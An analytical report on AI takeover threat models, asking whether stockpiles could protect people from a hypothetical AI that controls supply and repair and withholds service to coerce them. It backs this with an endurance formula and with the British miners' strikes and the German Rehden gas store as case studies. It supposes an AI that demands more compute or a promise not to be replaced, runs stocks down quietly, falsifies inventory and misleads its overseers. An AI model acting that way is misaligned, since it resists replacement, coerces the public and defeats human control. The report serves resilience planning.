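# Stockpiles as a defence against an AI system that controls resupply and repair

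## Why a reserve that works in an ordinary emergency may fail here

A reserve is anything people keep for a time when normal supply stops. Most reserves are goods, such as grain in a silo, diesel beside a hospital generator, or a few weeks of medicine in a warehouse. Spare machines, trained people and paper records also count, because stored fuel is no use to a town if nobody can restart the pump. Governments, firms and households keep reserves against storms, strikes, wars and breakdowns, and they tend to size them by how long such interruptions usually last.

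A reserve that lasts through an ordinary emergency may run out if an AI system controls ordering, warehousing, transport and repair. The system could withhold food, power, medicine or transport until people gave it what it wanted, and it would also control the work that normally ends an interruption. In this report, a coercer is any party, human or not, that does this. Service denial is the withholding itself, whether it cuts off the good or only the means of restoring a broken service. Human coercers have used sieges and embargoes this way for centuries. No AI system today controls an economy's supplies in this way, and none has tried it.

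Researchers usually discuss such a system as a case of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The cost matters for stockpiles because people might know exactly which machines to switch off but not dare to, since the same machines keep the shops supplied.

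The review lists three conditions that would have to coincide for loss of control: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that offers the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how important the processes are that the system touches (criticality), the channels through which it can act (access) and what people have authorised it to do (permissions). A system that managed a country's fuel or food logistics would rate high on all three just by doing its job. In February 2026 the review judged that AI systems showed early signs of the necessary capabilities but still fell short. That assessment goes out of date quickly, since the same review reported that the time for which agents can work alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Limited access is a better reason for saying that nobody faces this threat yet, because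 although AI systems already place some orders, people can still overrule them and ring a supplier.

### Why withholding asks less of a system than force

A system that tried to win by violence would have to beat the people who resisted and then manage without them. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, pointed out in an older post that if everyone on Earth died tomorrow, the AI would probably stop working too, because people run the power plants and make replacements for the countless grid parts that can break. A system that planned to take power by killing people would first need robots and factories to take over all that work.

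An AI system could coerce a city while leaving its technicians alive and working, on the system's terms. Suppose the system buys the treatment chemicals for the city's waterworks. It stops placing orders, sends the lorries elsewhere, or never requests a part needed for a repair. It then tells the city that deliveries will resume once the city grants it something, perhaps more computing power or a promise not to replace it. The city has to weigh giving in against going without water. Much of the danger is that the demand can be modest, because a city that would fight to keep its government might well hand over a data centre to get its water back.

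A system that controls supply can also do without some of the harder skills it would otherwise need to survive an attempted shutdown, such as hiding, copying itself to other machines or disabling the monitoring. If deliveries stop when the system stops, people hesitate to shut it down. Still, an open demand would reveal the system as an enemy, which quiet misbehaviour avoids, and it is doubtful whether the system could withhold supplies for long without force.

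### Dependence that people build themselves

People may give an AI system control of resupply and repair. *Takeover Not Required*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, argues that powerful AI systems will have no need to seize the economy or infrastructure, because people will gladly hand over control.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a broader process of this kind, which they call gradual disempowerment. In this process, incremental improvements in AI cause people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden seizure of power. People influence these institutions through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the institutions cannot run without human work and thought. As AI takes over that work and thought, both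 kinds of influence weaken.

In a supply chain, delegation to AI would reinforce itself. For example, a grocery distributor lets an AI system forecast demand and place orders because it costs less. The planners who used to do this find other jobs, and suppliers rebuild their software around the new system. Competitors do the same or lose on price. After a few years, there are too few planners left to hire back, so delegating the next task looks cheap compared with reversing the last delegation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls the end state "slow capture", a dependence across critical sectors that builds up over years while human skills and oversight decay.

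This dependence can develop without any system having bad aims, but it makes it easier for a system that does have them to win. A system that already runs the warehouses can coerce people by stopping work, without the great deal of capability and luck it would need to break in. Dependence also weakens the response, because empty shelves next week are easier to picture than a loss of control some years away. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, the most visible downsides of restraint grow as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, even if the risks of carrying on are larger.

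The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment theory either rely on misaligned AI (systems whose behaviour conflicts with what people intend) or end with power in the hands of a few people, who would still own the capital. This may well be right, but it does little to reassure anyone with a stockpile. The AI system making the threat here is misaligned by assumption, and a small group of people who commanded such a system could make the same threat. Owning a warehouse also does not help much if the owner cannot open its doors.

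The essay's other objection, that slow problems leave time to respond, is stronger. If dependence takes years to build, people can spend those years filling stores and keeping manual skills alive, provided they notice. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related criticism that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. An interruption would stop dependence from growing, but it would not bring back the planners.

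Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating work to an AI system does not by itself disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, ways of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. For a food or power supply, the test is whether people could take the work back and how long that would take.

### The argument against relying on a stockpile

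The case against relying on a stockpile runs as follows.

1. A reserve covers the gap between what people use and what still arrives, and it holds a finite amount.
2. Ordinary gaps end. Somebody repairs the fault, or a supplier that earns nothing while it withholds its goods decides to sell again.
3. A coercer that runs both repair and restocking can block the repair, and it has no need of the sales.
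4. The gap therefore lasts as long as the coercer keeps it open.
5. A finite stock runs out during a gap with no end.
6. On that day people face the choice they faced on the first day, to concede or go without. The stock has only postponed it.

Suppose the waterworks holds thirty days of treatment chemicals. That is more than four times what it needs if a flood closes the road for a week. But if the AI system that places the orders stops placing them, the chemicals will run out in thirty days unless the waterworks finds another way to get more. The system probably knows the date, since it kept the inventory.

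The logic holds up, but its premises are open to doubt, and a judgement about any real reserve depends on testing them.

Steps 3 and 4 need the coercer to control every route by which goods and repairs reach people. Real control would have gaps, which might include a second chemical supplier that takes orders by telephone, a farmer with a lorry, or an engineer who can work the valves by hand. Supply that the coercer cannot stop makes the stock last longer, and if people cut their use far enough to live on that inflow, the stock need never run out. Endurance, the time that people can last, therefore depends on inflow and use as well as the size of the stock. Checking who holds the stock, who refills it and who can repair the service is a way to look for these gaps.

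The argument also assumes that the coercer can wait. Unlike a company, it may not care about lost sales, but the point that AI Impacts made about killing everyone applies here in a weaker form. A system that starves the people who maintain its power stations damages its own electricity supply, and each week of denial gives people more reason to shut it down whatever the consequences. It is hard to judge in advance how long a coercer would wait, and that question should be considered together with how a reserve affects the threat itself.

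The argument depends most on the premise that people cannot build another supply in time. The rebuild time is how long they need to meet their reduced demand without the coercer's help, and the size of a reserve means very little unless we know it. If the waterworks could find and connect a new source of chemicals in twenty days, its thirty-day stock would defeat the threat outright, and step 6 would be false. If that took ninety days, the city would have no chemicals for two months, and the stock would only have postponed the choice.

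### Custody, replenishment and restoration

A coercer could defeat the same thirty days of chemicals in quite different ways, depending on what it controls.

Custody is practical control over the store, which includes owning it, keeping its records, and being able to open it and move its contents. If the coercer has custody, a reserve meant to last the city thirty days can fail on the first day. The drums may be behind an electronic lock that the coercer operates, in a depot whose database lists them under the wrong code, or two hundred kilometres away with no lorry to fetch them.

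Replenishment is the refilling of a reserve, including the forecasting, ordering and transport this requires. A coercer that controls only replenishment cannot interfere with the supplies people already hold. Before a crisis, it can let stocks fall a little each month and justify each cut with a plausible forecast. Once the crisis begins, it ensures that nothing taken from the reserve is replaced.

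A coercer can prevent restoration, which means bringing a failed or withheld service back into operation, without cutting off the supply of chemicals. If a main pump has stopped and the coercer controls the replacement part or the software needed to restart the pump, the city can't use its thirty-day reserve of chemicals because it has no water to treat.

People who worry about a reserve tend to enlarge it, which helps when resupply stops but not when they are locked out of the store. If a pump fails, a larger stock helps only if it can replace the service the pump provided. Bottled water can do that for a while, but chemicals cannot.

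*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, describes a hypothetical failure of an AI system that controls both supply records and resupply. A defence ministry gives an AI logistics system access to its inventory databases, procurement, transport and budget tools, and rushes it into service with little adversarial testing. The system starts to reroute supplies according to its own threat assessments and to buy things that its commanders did not intend. Its explanations satisfy the people who question it. Over six months the supply chain shifts until commanders can hardly overrule the system without disrupting operations, and a force in the field runs short of supplies. The scenario is invented, so it is not evidence that this will happen, but each step is mundane and the system never threatens anybody.

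### Systems that make no threat, and shutdowns that people order

A reserve may have to cope with situations in which no one is coercing anyone. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which a system intentionally works against human control, from accidental loss of control, which arises from interactions among many systems and institutions. His examples of the accidental kind include a society that has depended on AI for so long that it has lost its survival skills, or can no longer agree to switch the systems off. The AI in such a society makes no demands, but ministers never use their legal power to shut it down because they have no other way to move the food.

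Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by looking at what AI systems can access, in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They describe a "state of vulnerability" in which advanced systems have, or could get, enough resources and permissions to cause loss of control once something triggers it. They think the trigger could be misalignment or just a malfunction. They expect society to reach this state eventually, as AI improves and economic and strategic pressures push it into higher-stakes work, unless people deliberately manage those trends.

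A reserve would matter just as much if people themselves ended the AI system's control of resupply and repair. In Gruetzemacher's plan for responding to a loss of control, the mildest measures disrupt no more than a single data centre. Stronger ones cut off computing clusters, networks and robots, and the most extreme shut down power and production, which would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. He expects a network outage of some days to cause severe shortages, because supply chains depend so heavily on digital infrastructure.

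He also explains why a shutdown of this kind might have no clear end. If people restore the networks before they have removed the rogue system, they face the same threat again, so the measures have to stay until someone has verified that the system is gone. A contained system might leave dormant copies on ordinary consumer devices. The surest remedy he considers is to keep some of the measures in place indefinitely or to replace the network and computing hardware altogether, but he doubts that anyone would choose this short of a near-existential disaster. Even so, step 4 of the argument, the gap with no fixed end, can happen even if no coercer wants to keep it open.

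The same food, fuel, medicine and manual skills would be useful in all of these situations. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they believe the population can survive it. He thinks food is probably the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their findings.

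People who order a shutdown of the AI system choose the date, so they can fill the stores and print the records first. An AI system that cut off supplies to coerce people would choose the date itself, perhaps in midwinter when, as Gruetzemacher notes, cold countries would be most exposed to a loss of natural gas. It could also have run the stocks down beforehand. A reserve that could outlast the coercion would probably outlast a shutdown too, unless its locks and inventory run on the system that people have switched off.

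## Work out how long the reserve lasts and how long it must last

The waterworks arrived at thirty days by dividing the tonnes in its store by the tonnes it uses on an ordinary day. That is good enough for a flood. In a long cutoff people would use less than usual, and some deliveries might still get through, so the sum needs two more terms:

Endurance = S / (c × D − I)

S is the usable stock, meaning what people can find, reach, move and use without the coercer's help. D is normal daily use. Under rationing, people keep up a share c of normal use, so c is 1 if nobody cuts back and 0.8 if the city manages on four-fifths. I is the independent inflow, the new supply per day that the coercer cannot stop. The bottom of the fraction is the net draw, the amount by which the stock shrinks each day.

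Suppose the store holds 30 tonnes and the plant normally uses one tonne a day. With no rationing and no deliveries, the chemicals last 30 days. If the city cuts its use by a fifth, they last 37 and a half. A second supplier who takes orders by telephone and drives his own lorry could extend this further. If he brings 0.4 tonnes a day while the city keeps rationing, the net draw falls to 0.4 tonnes a day and the stock lasts 75 days. At 0.6 tonnes a day it lasts 150 days, and at 0.7 it lasts 300. At 0.8 his deliveries match the city's use, and the stock lasts indefinitely.

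The supplier's first 0.4 tonnes a day made the reserve last about five weeks longer, and the next 0.3 added more than seven months. That is encouraging for anyone who can find some inflow, but it also makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. If a city counted on 0.7 tonnes a day and got 0.6, it would lose only a seventh of its deliveries, but the reserve would last half as long. It is safer to include only the inflow that people have tested, and then to repeat the calculation with slightly less.

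### The time to beat

In an ordinary outage the reserve has to last longer than the outage. Planners can look up how long past floods closed the road and add a margin. Against a coercer that can keep the cutoff going, the figure to beat is the rebuild time. The reserve is enough only if

Endurance > rebuild time

With the second supplier bringing 0.4 tonnes a day, the waterworks can run for 75 days. If connecting a new source of chemicals takes 90 days, the reserve runs out 15 days too soon. The gap could be closed by storing six more tonnes, getting another 0.07 tonnes a day from the supplier, rationing to 73 per cent of normal use instead of 80, or having a crew that could do the job in 75 days. Some reserves, such as spare parts and practised crews, help by raising the inflow or shortening the rebuild, not by adding to the stock.

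The reserve must last from the day deliveries stop until the rebuild is finished, including any time before work starts. The waterworks may well mistake the missing deliveries for a software fault at first. If it spends ten days on that theory, it needs a hundred days of reserves to cover a ninety-day rebuild.

New supply usually returns in stages, which reduces the stock needed. The rationed city uses 0.8 tonnes a day. Without the second supplier, it needs a stock of 36 tonnes if a new source builds up evenly to full supply over ninety days, but 72 tonnes if the source delivers nothing until the ninetieth day. The formula with a single fixed inflow does not account for this difference, so it is worth calculating a real reserve week by week.

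### The first thing to run out

Treating water also takes electricity, working pumps and somebody who knows the plant. Each essential input has its own stock, inflow and endurance. If an input has no substitute, the whole service stops when it runs out, however much is left of the others. A waterworks with 75 days of chemicals and four days of diesel for its generator can run for four days once the grid goes down.

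Electricity is often the supply that runs out first. In *Crisis Management in the Power Industry*, an insiders' history of how Britain's electricity supply came through a series of disputes, Ledger and Sallis (1995) write that when electricity fails, petrol pumps stop, gas stops flowing, telephones and water supplies are cut off, and food spoils without refrigeration. They add that little electricity can be stored, so the reserve has to consist of fuel and whatever else a power station needs to burn it.

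In 1972 the British government learned that power stations need more than coal to keep running. On 9 January the National Union of Mineworkers (NUM) began its first national strike since 1926, over pay, when most of the country's electricity came from coal. *The 1972 Miners' Strike* (Phillips, 2006) cites the minutes of a meeting four days later, at which officials concluded that picketing the power stations would achieve little because most of the coal was already inside.

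They were right about where the coal was. But a coal station also needs oil to light its boilers and diesel for the machines that move the coal, and members of other unions would not take supplies across a picket line. At Longannet, a very large station in Fife, some miners paid a trawler skipper to take them out to a Danish tanker bringing the lighting oil. The tanker still landed its cargo, but pickets elsewhere were more successful.

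According to Hansard (1972), the House of Lords heard on 15 February that the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the power stations of England and Wales, held more than 4.5 million tons of coal but could use only about half, because of pickets and a lack of lighting oil. The usable half would last about two more weeks, and a fresh supply of oil would add ten days. At that rate of burning, the lack of oil alone was making about 1.6 million tons of coal unusable.

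So S was a little over two million tons, whatever the stock records showed. Four days earlier, on 11 February, an MP had reminded the government that Sir Stanley Brown of the CEGB was speaking a month before of stocks for eight or nine weeks (Hansard). John Davies, the Secretary of State for Trade and Industry, rejected this entirely, though he had already admitted that the government had not fully realised how far picketing could hold back the electricity industry. The same afternoon, less than five weeks into the strike, he announced that most larger industrial users would get no electricity on Sundays and three other days each week.

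### What rationing bought

Davies reported in Hansard that by 17 February the restrictions, the rota of disconnections and the public's own savings had together reduced coal burning by about 35 per cent. That makes c about 0.65, at which a stock with no inflow lasts a little over 50 per cent longer. The cuts also put about a million and a half people temporarily out of work.

Britain could save 35 per cent of its coal by using only about 27 per cent less electricity, if stations that ran on other fuels worked at full output before and during the cuts. Those stations could carry 20 to 25 per cent of the normal load. When a substitute meets part of the demand, a given cut in use saves a larger share of the scarce fuel, because all of the saving comes off that fuel.

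Davies also said that once the coal was gone, the other stations could supply essential services, with very little left for homes or industry. In the formula, inflow then equals use and endurance has no limit, but only at a c of 0.2 to 0.25 and only while the other stations keep getting their fuel. Most supplies probably have some level of use at which the stock never runs out, but living at that level for months is difficult.

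### Rebuilding uses up stock

The miners' leaders and the government reached a settlement in the early hours of 19 February. Power stations, including those in Scotland, held 5.4 million tons of coal that day, according to Hansard, while power cuts were still in force. On 21 February Davies told the Commons that it would take about four weeks to get back to normal (Hansard). People had to move coal into position and refill the stocks of lighting oil and other supplies.

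On 28 February an MP suggested that coal must by then be reaching the power stations faster than they burned it. Davies replied that stocks were still falling slightly despite the deliveries, and that he hoped for normal output in ten to fourteen days (Hansard, 28 February). As the restrictions were lifted, demand was recovering about as fast as the coal supply.

The reserve has to cover the net draw over the whole rebuild plus whatever the restart uses, so a reserve that reaches zero on the day the new supply starts is too small. If the waterworks needs three tonnes of chemicals to test and flush its new source, the reserve it needs for a ninety-day rebuild with the second supplier rises from 36 tonnes to 39.

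### The strike of 1984–85

In February 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government dropped a round of pit closures within a week because a strike looked likely and, as Vinen (2019) recounts in *A War of Position*, the coal stocks would not have lasted long. Over the next three summers the Central Electricity Generating Board moved surplus coal from the pits to the power stations, where a strike would not put it out of reach. The government also had the board build up the other materials the stations needed.

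David Metz, then a civil servant in the Department of Energy, gives the figures in History Today's *How the Miners' Strike Was Lost*. Power stations held a record 34 million tonnes of coal in October 1983. Winter demand and an overtime ban cut the stock to 23 million by March 1984, when the NUM, now led by Arthur Scargill, struck over pit closures. If all coal supplies had stopped then, and the CEGB had used as much oil and nuclear power as it could, the stock would have lasted about six months.

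Six months is 26 weeks, so the net draw in that forecast was about 0.88 million tonnes a week. With no inflow, this equals c × D for coal, and it already accounts for the coal saved by burning oil.

Some coal still came in because the union had split. At the end of March about 60 of the 170 pits were still working to some degree, most of them in Nottinghamshire and the Midlands. Deliveries to the CEGB rose from 300,000 tonnes a week in early April to 450,000 by the end of May and 650,000 by September. Putting each of these rates into the formula with the original 23 million tonnes gives a very different estimate of how long the reserve would last.

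| Coal delivered per week | Net draw per week | Endurance of 23 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 million tonnes | 26 weeks |
| 0.30 million tonnes (early April) | 0.58 million tonnes | about 40 weeks |
| 0.45 million tonnes (end of May) | 0.43 million tonnes | about 53 weeks |
| 0.65 million tonnes (September) | 0.23 million tonnes | about 100 weeks |

September's deliveries replaced about three-quarters of the coal the power stations burned. At that rate, the stock would last nearly four times as long as it would with no deliveries. The miners went back to work in the 51st week of the strike. For 23 million tonnes to last that long, the power stations needed average deliveries of about 0.43 million tonnes a week, roughly half of what they burned. The working pits passed that level during May.

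Saving fuel also extended the reserve by more once coal was arriving. Peter Walker, the Energy Secretary, launched an "energy efficiency campaign" that never mentioned the strike. The former BBC correspondent Nicholas Jones, working from released Cabinet papers, describes it as a covert attempt to cut coal use by up to a tenth. A saving that size adds not quite three weeks with no deliveries, but at September's rate of delivery it makes the reserve last about three years instead of about two.

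### How good the simple sum is

Every row of the table starts from a full stock, but deliveries grew while the stock fell. A week-by-week calculation from mid-March, with deliveries rising evenly between Metz's figures, leaves about 13 million tonnes at the end of August. Hansard (1984) gives the official figure for that date as 15.5 million. The two counts may not cover quite the same stations, but the estimate is clearly in the right region and somewhat low.

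On these numbers the stations burned nearer 0.77 million tonnes a week than 0.88 million. They may have used more oil than forecast, or the forecast may have excluded the last few million tonnes as unusable. If three million had to stay in the yards, burning the remaining 20 million over 26 weeks also comes to 0.77 million a week.

A minimum like that makes sense because a national total doesn't show which stations have no stock. In February 1972 Longannet still had ample coal and was probably generating half the electricity of southern Scotland, because the other stations were running out.

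The calculation also leaves out the season. A strike that begins in March is followed by months of lighter evenings, when less electricity is needed for lighting. In the winter before the strike, stocks fell by 11 million tonnes in about five months, even though the pits were working and only overtime was banned. Metz thinks a united strike starting in the autumn would have been very hard to beat. Weather also mattered in 1972, when stocks fell more slowly than expected, which Hansard for 7 February attributes to economising and good weather.

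Oil, which usually gets too little attention, accounted for 44 per cent of the electricity in the public supply between April and December 1984, measured by fuel used, a junior energy minister told the Commons (Hansard, 1985). Coal can have provided at most 56 per cent, and less once nuclear power is counted, compared with over 80 per cent a few years before. So coal's share fell by at least 30 per cent. A similar saving in 1972 had required power cuts and mass layoffs, but this time nobody restricted the supply.

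By the autumn the CEGB was receiving about as much coal as it burned. According to Hansard, Walker told the Commons on 26 November that stocks were about the same as on 26 August and that there would be no power cuts that winter if coal supplies continued.

### Officials who disagreed by months

Nobody in government could be sure of this at the time. In July 1984 Norman Tebbit, the Trade and Industry Secretary, warned Thatcher privately that, at the rate coal was then arriving, stocks would last only until mid-January 1985. Later that month Sir Walter Marshall, the CEGB's chairman, told her that June 1985 was a safe date and that he was aiming for November. Jones found both estimates in the same set of papers.

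A modest difference in the net draw would explain the gap between the two dates. If the stations held about 16 million tonnes that July, Tebbit's date implies a draw of roughly 0.64 million tonnes a week and Marshall's safe date implies roughly 0.35 million. That difference of about 0.3 million tonnes a week, a third of the original forecast burn, moves the end date by five months.

Marshall knew about secret measures to increase supply, which helps to explain his optimism. Some nuclear stations were running past their overhaul dates, and some oil stations were running above their rated capacity. His forecast was the most confident official estimate, but he told Thatcher that it depended on coal output from Nottinghamshire and the other working pits, and that very little else mattered.

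Estimates from before the strike varied just as much. In March 1983 the Downing Street adviser John Vereker wrote that he had glimpsed "indefinite endurance" on the horizon. He thought nine months was within reach at little extra cost and twelve months for another £70 million, but endurance without limit would need a very expensive conversion of the main coal stations to burn oil as well. Jones, in *Cabinet records reveal how news media was misled over power cut threat*, takes the note to mean that the CEGB was almost ready to guarantee supplies however long a strike lasted, which is more than it supports. Vinen found that in 1984 planners still spoke of not much more than six months.

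The planners could count the coal in the yards but could not know the inflow, because it depended on what miners would decide. In July 1984 Thatcher's private secretary, Andrew Turnbull, admitted that the government had not foreseen how solid the working miners would be, how much coal could go by road or how long the strikers would hold out. His minute is in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Release of MT's private files for 1984*. The first two unknowns affected the inflow, I, and the third determined how long the stocks had to last.

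### Would a united strike have won?

Metz has no doubt that if the strike had been solid and no new coal had reached the power stations, the miners would have outlasted the stocks and the government would have had to back down. He also thinks the government's position would have been strong for only about three of the six months, because rationing would have had to start well before the coal ran out and everyone could have watched the heaps shrink. On that view, only the first half of the stock would have been useful for bargaining.

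Even a desperate government would have struggled to get more coal to the power stations. *Coal haul problems* (Commercial Motor, 1984) put the stock at the pits at about 20 million tonnes in October 1984, but this coal normally travelled by rail. Before the strike, officials had looked at using troops to fetch it. Moving half a million tons a week for twenty weeks would have taken 4,000 to 5,000 lorry movements a day, and the power station workers might have refused to handle the coal.

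Coal of this kind counts in the formula as an inflow, limited by the lorries, and it would not have been enough. Twenty weeks of deliveries at half a million tons a week would have added about ten million to the 23 million, enough to last 37 weeks. Adding all 20 million tonnes would have extended that to about 49 weeks. The miners held out for 51 weeks, the last few months in winter, so Metz's judgement holds even against a generous version of the objection.

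The working pits were not safe either. Jones's *Arthur Scargill would have won* describes the government's secret 1985 review, which traced the outcome to the first week, when Thatcher pressed the Home Secretary to have the police keep the pits open. For much of the strike, more than 7,000 officers from other forces were on duty in the coalfields. Vinen points out that much of the coal the CEGB burned was still underground when the strike began. A large stock gave the government time, but the government won because enough people kept digging coal and enough police were there to make that possible.

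### Where strikers are a poor guide

The miners had no wages while they were on strike. Their slow return to work sped up sharply from November, and by February more than half of the NUM's members were not on strike. They had also disagreed about the strike from the beginning. The union never held a national ballot, and in Nottinghamshire 73 per cent had voted against striking.

An AI system would not lose wages by withholding work, as strikers do, and copies of a single system might not split as the miners did in 1984, when most of those in Nottinghamshire kept working. Systems from rival companies could conceivably fall out with one another, but it would be reckless to count on that as inflow in the formula. The 51 weeks that the strike lasted should not be the target for a reserve, because the government only had to outlast the strikers, whereas people facing an AI system that did not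 tire would have to replace what it withheld.

Replacing coal would have taken far longer than any stock could last. Ministers had liked nuclear power since 1979, partly because it would free them from the miners, but Vinen notes that they did not commission any new reactors until after the strike. The 23 million tonnes of coal would therefore have failed the rebuild-time test.

The NUM also controlled only one fuel. Oil kept reaching the power stations, although two dock strikes in the summer of 1984 alarmed ministers. An AI system that ran ordering and transport for the whole energy supply could have stopped the oil on the same day as the coal. If the power stations had then burned coal in place of all that oil, with no rationing, the 23 million tonnes would have lasted about fifteen weeks instead of twenty-six.

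Finally, the miners had to guess how long the stocks would last, because Walker had ordered the CEGB to keep its fuel stocks and the output of each station secret. In June 1984 Scargill announced, on the basis of a leak, that stocks were down to 15 million tons and that the government was preparing power cuts for August and September. Even if he had the stock right, deliveries of half a million tonnes a week would have made it last until about the following March. An AI system that kept the CEGB's inventory and placed its orders would have had the value of every term in the formula and could have changed some of them before anyone noticed.

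## Check who holds the stock and whether people can move it

The S in the endurance formula is usable stock, which is usually less than the amount on record. In 1972 about half of the CEGB's coal was unusable for lack of lighting oil. Some of the recorded stock may also belong to someone else, or have expired without being taken off the list.

In the waterworks example, the records show 30 tonnes of chemicals. A crew sent to count them finds that three tonnes have expired and another eleven are in a depot outside the city, behind an electronic lock that the AI system operates. At four-fifths of normal use, the remaining 16 tonnes last 20 days, whereas the full 30 would have lasted 37 and a half.

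People also have to get those 16 tonnes to the plant fast enough. Call M the amount they can move per day without the coercer's help. The city gets its full ration only if

M ≥ c × D − I

so people must be able to move at least the net draw. The rationed city uses 0.8 tonnes a day. If a crew with a hired van can shift only half a tonne, the plant is 0.3 tonnes short on the first day, with an almost full store behind it. If the second supplier brings his 0.4 tonnes to the door, the crew has only 0.4 left to move and can manage.

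Very large stores can only be emptied so fast, too. S&P Global's *Russia's Gazprom sees 1 Bcm of gas in European storage sites* (2021) reports that Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, held a record 72.6 billion cubic metres in its underground stores inside Russia at the end of October 2021 and could release at most 848 million a day. Emptying them would have taken at least 86 days, however cold the winter.

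### Questions to ask about a store

Asking these questions in order saves time, because a bad answer early on can make the later ones pointless. For example, a crew with forklifts and lorries can't move the stock if it is locked out of the site.

1. Who owns the building, who owns the goods inside it, and who has a claim on any empty space? These can be three different parties.
2. Who can open it? The people who hold the keys, passwords and valve controls on an ordinary Tuesday may not be the people with the legal right.
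3. Where are the records, and could somebody find a given pallet with the screens dark? Large warehouses often put goods wherever there is room, so the list of locations matters as much as the key.
4. Who picks, loads and drives, and how would anyone get hold of them?
5. Which of these steps stop when the automated system stops, and how much could people move by hand instead?

If the coercer runs the automated system, people also need to consider how the coercer could misuse it while it is still running. It could send lorries to the wrong town or list stock that isn't there, and a crew that trusts a false list may lose more time than a crew with no list.

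A Russian gas company's storage site in Germany is a good case for examining ownership and access. The 2025 cyberattacks on three food companies are more useful for examining records and manual work.

### A gas store on German soil that Germany did not control

Rehden, in north-west Germany, is the country's largest underground gas store and can hold about 4 billion cubic metres. Its operator in early 2022 was Astora, a subsidiary of Gazprom Germania, which belonged to Gazprom's export arm.

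On 7 May 2022, Germany's Rehden gas store held 0.25 terawatt-hours (TWh) out of a possible 43.7, or 0.6 per cent, according to S&P Global's *Germany begins 'intensive' work to procure gas for Rehden storage* (2022). At Germany's average rate of use that year, a full Rehden would have supplied the country for about 18 days, but the gas it held would have lasted two and a half hours. German stores were 36 per cent full on average at the time, according to *Germany begins filling western Europe's biggest gas storage site* (Eckert, Steitz and Kaeckenhoff, Reuters).

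Astora, which ran the site, said it was not responsible. It told S&P Global that an operator has "no influence on customer behavior" and that only the customers who have booked space decide how much gas goes in or out. Those customers had no duty to store any gas until Germany passed a law that spring. A list of national reserves that included "Rehden, 4 billion cubic metres" would therefore have given the site's capacity rather than the amount of gas stored there.

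### Why Rehden was empty

One explanation is political. Michał Kędzierski, of the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, writes in *Germany* that German stores as a whole were only 25 per cent full at the end of that winter, an unprecedented low, partly because of Gazprom's deliberate actions. Rehden had been almost empty since autumn 2021, unlike the other German sites.

The other explanation is commercial. Russia had drawn a record 60.6 billion cubic metres from its own stores in the winter of 2020–21, and Gazprom spent the following summer and autumn refilling them. According to the 2021 S&P Global report, this was thought to be one factor behind Gazprom's low deliveries to Europe.

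The commercial explanation fits the summer better than the months that followed. In late October President Putin asked Gazprom to start restocking five European sites once the domestic programme ended. It ended on 8 November, yet Gazprom expected to have only 1 billion cubic metres in its European stores by the end of December, compared with plans for almost 9 billion in 2020 and at least 11.4 billion in 2019. The 2019 figure was unusually high because Gazprom was insuring itself against the end of a transit agreement with Ukraine. But 1 billion is very little, even allowing for a November start, when people have already turned the heating on, and a very cold December in Russia.

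Both explanations may be partly true. A company that is short of gas, and that also gains influence when its customers are short, would have left Rehden empty for either reason. Germany could not tell from outside which reason applied, and a coercer that wanted to run down a reserve quietly would hope for that doubt. The practical question is who could leave the store empty, whatever their reasons.

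### How Germany took the store and filled it

Gazprom announced on 1 April 2022 that it had given up Gazprom Germania the day before. The German government had not approved the company's sale to Palmary, an obscure firm. Within days the energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, took over the shareholder's powers as a trustee. It could remove executives, hire staff and give the managers instructions, as Eckert and colleagues describe. The trustee it appointed, Egbert Laege, had small volumes of gas flowing into the Rehden storage site about a month later.

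Changing the owner was therefore quick, but the store the regulator took over was empty. The new Gas Storage Act required every site to be 80 per cent full on 1 October, 90 per cent full on 1 November and 40 per cent full on 1 February. In the summer the government raised the autumn targets to 85 and 95 per cent.

Existing contracts got in the way, because nobody else could use space that a customer had booked and left empty. Michael Kohl, who managed RWE's gas storage business, called this "a huge problem" at an industry conference that May. Operators gained the right to cancel such contracts only from 1 July, after which Trading Hub Europe, the company that runs the German gas market, would fill the space.

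Filling Rehden would have cost about €4.3 billion at the market price of 6 May, compared with roughly €1 billion a year earlier. The government set aside €16.5 billion for Trading Hub Europe, which bought gas through the summer almost regardless of price. Kędzierski notes that this pushed prices up further in Europe and elsewhere. By mid-November Germany's gas stores were full.

Germany filled its gas stores in 2022 mainly by burning less gas, rather than by importing more. Net imports were about 905 TWh in both 2021 and 2022. In 2021 Germany took 61 TWh more out of its stores than it put in, while in 2022 it put in 86 TWh more than it took out. That change of 147 TWh is close to the 150 TWh fall in German gas consumption. High prices, together with a mild spring and autumn, caused much of the fall, and operators also brought about 7 gigawatts of coal-fired power stations back into use.

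The supplier itself also helped Germany fill its stores. Russia cut its pipeline deliveries in stages, stopped them completely only at the end of August, and still accounted for 22 per cent of Germany's gas imports in 2022. That is roughly 317 TWh, more than three times what the stores gained over the year. Kędzierski thinks that without this gas it would have been much harder to fill the stores before winter, if it had been possible at all.

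### When people cannot seize the store or buy from anyone else

Germany had two options that people facing an AI coercer might lack. It could take over the gas store at Rehden, because the site was on German territory, the law allowed it, and there was a working company to take over. It could also buy gas from others, mostly Norway and sellers of liquefied gas who delivered through the Netherlands and Belgium, when Asian buyers wanted less.

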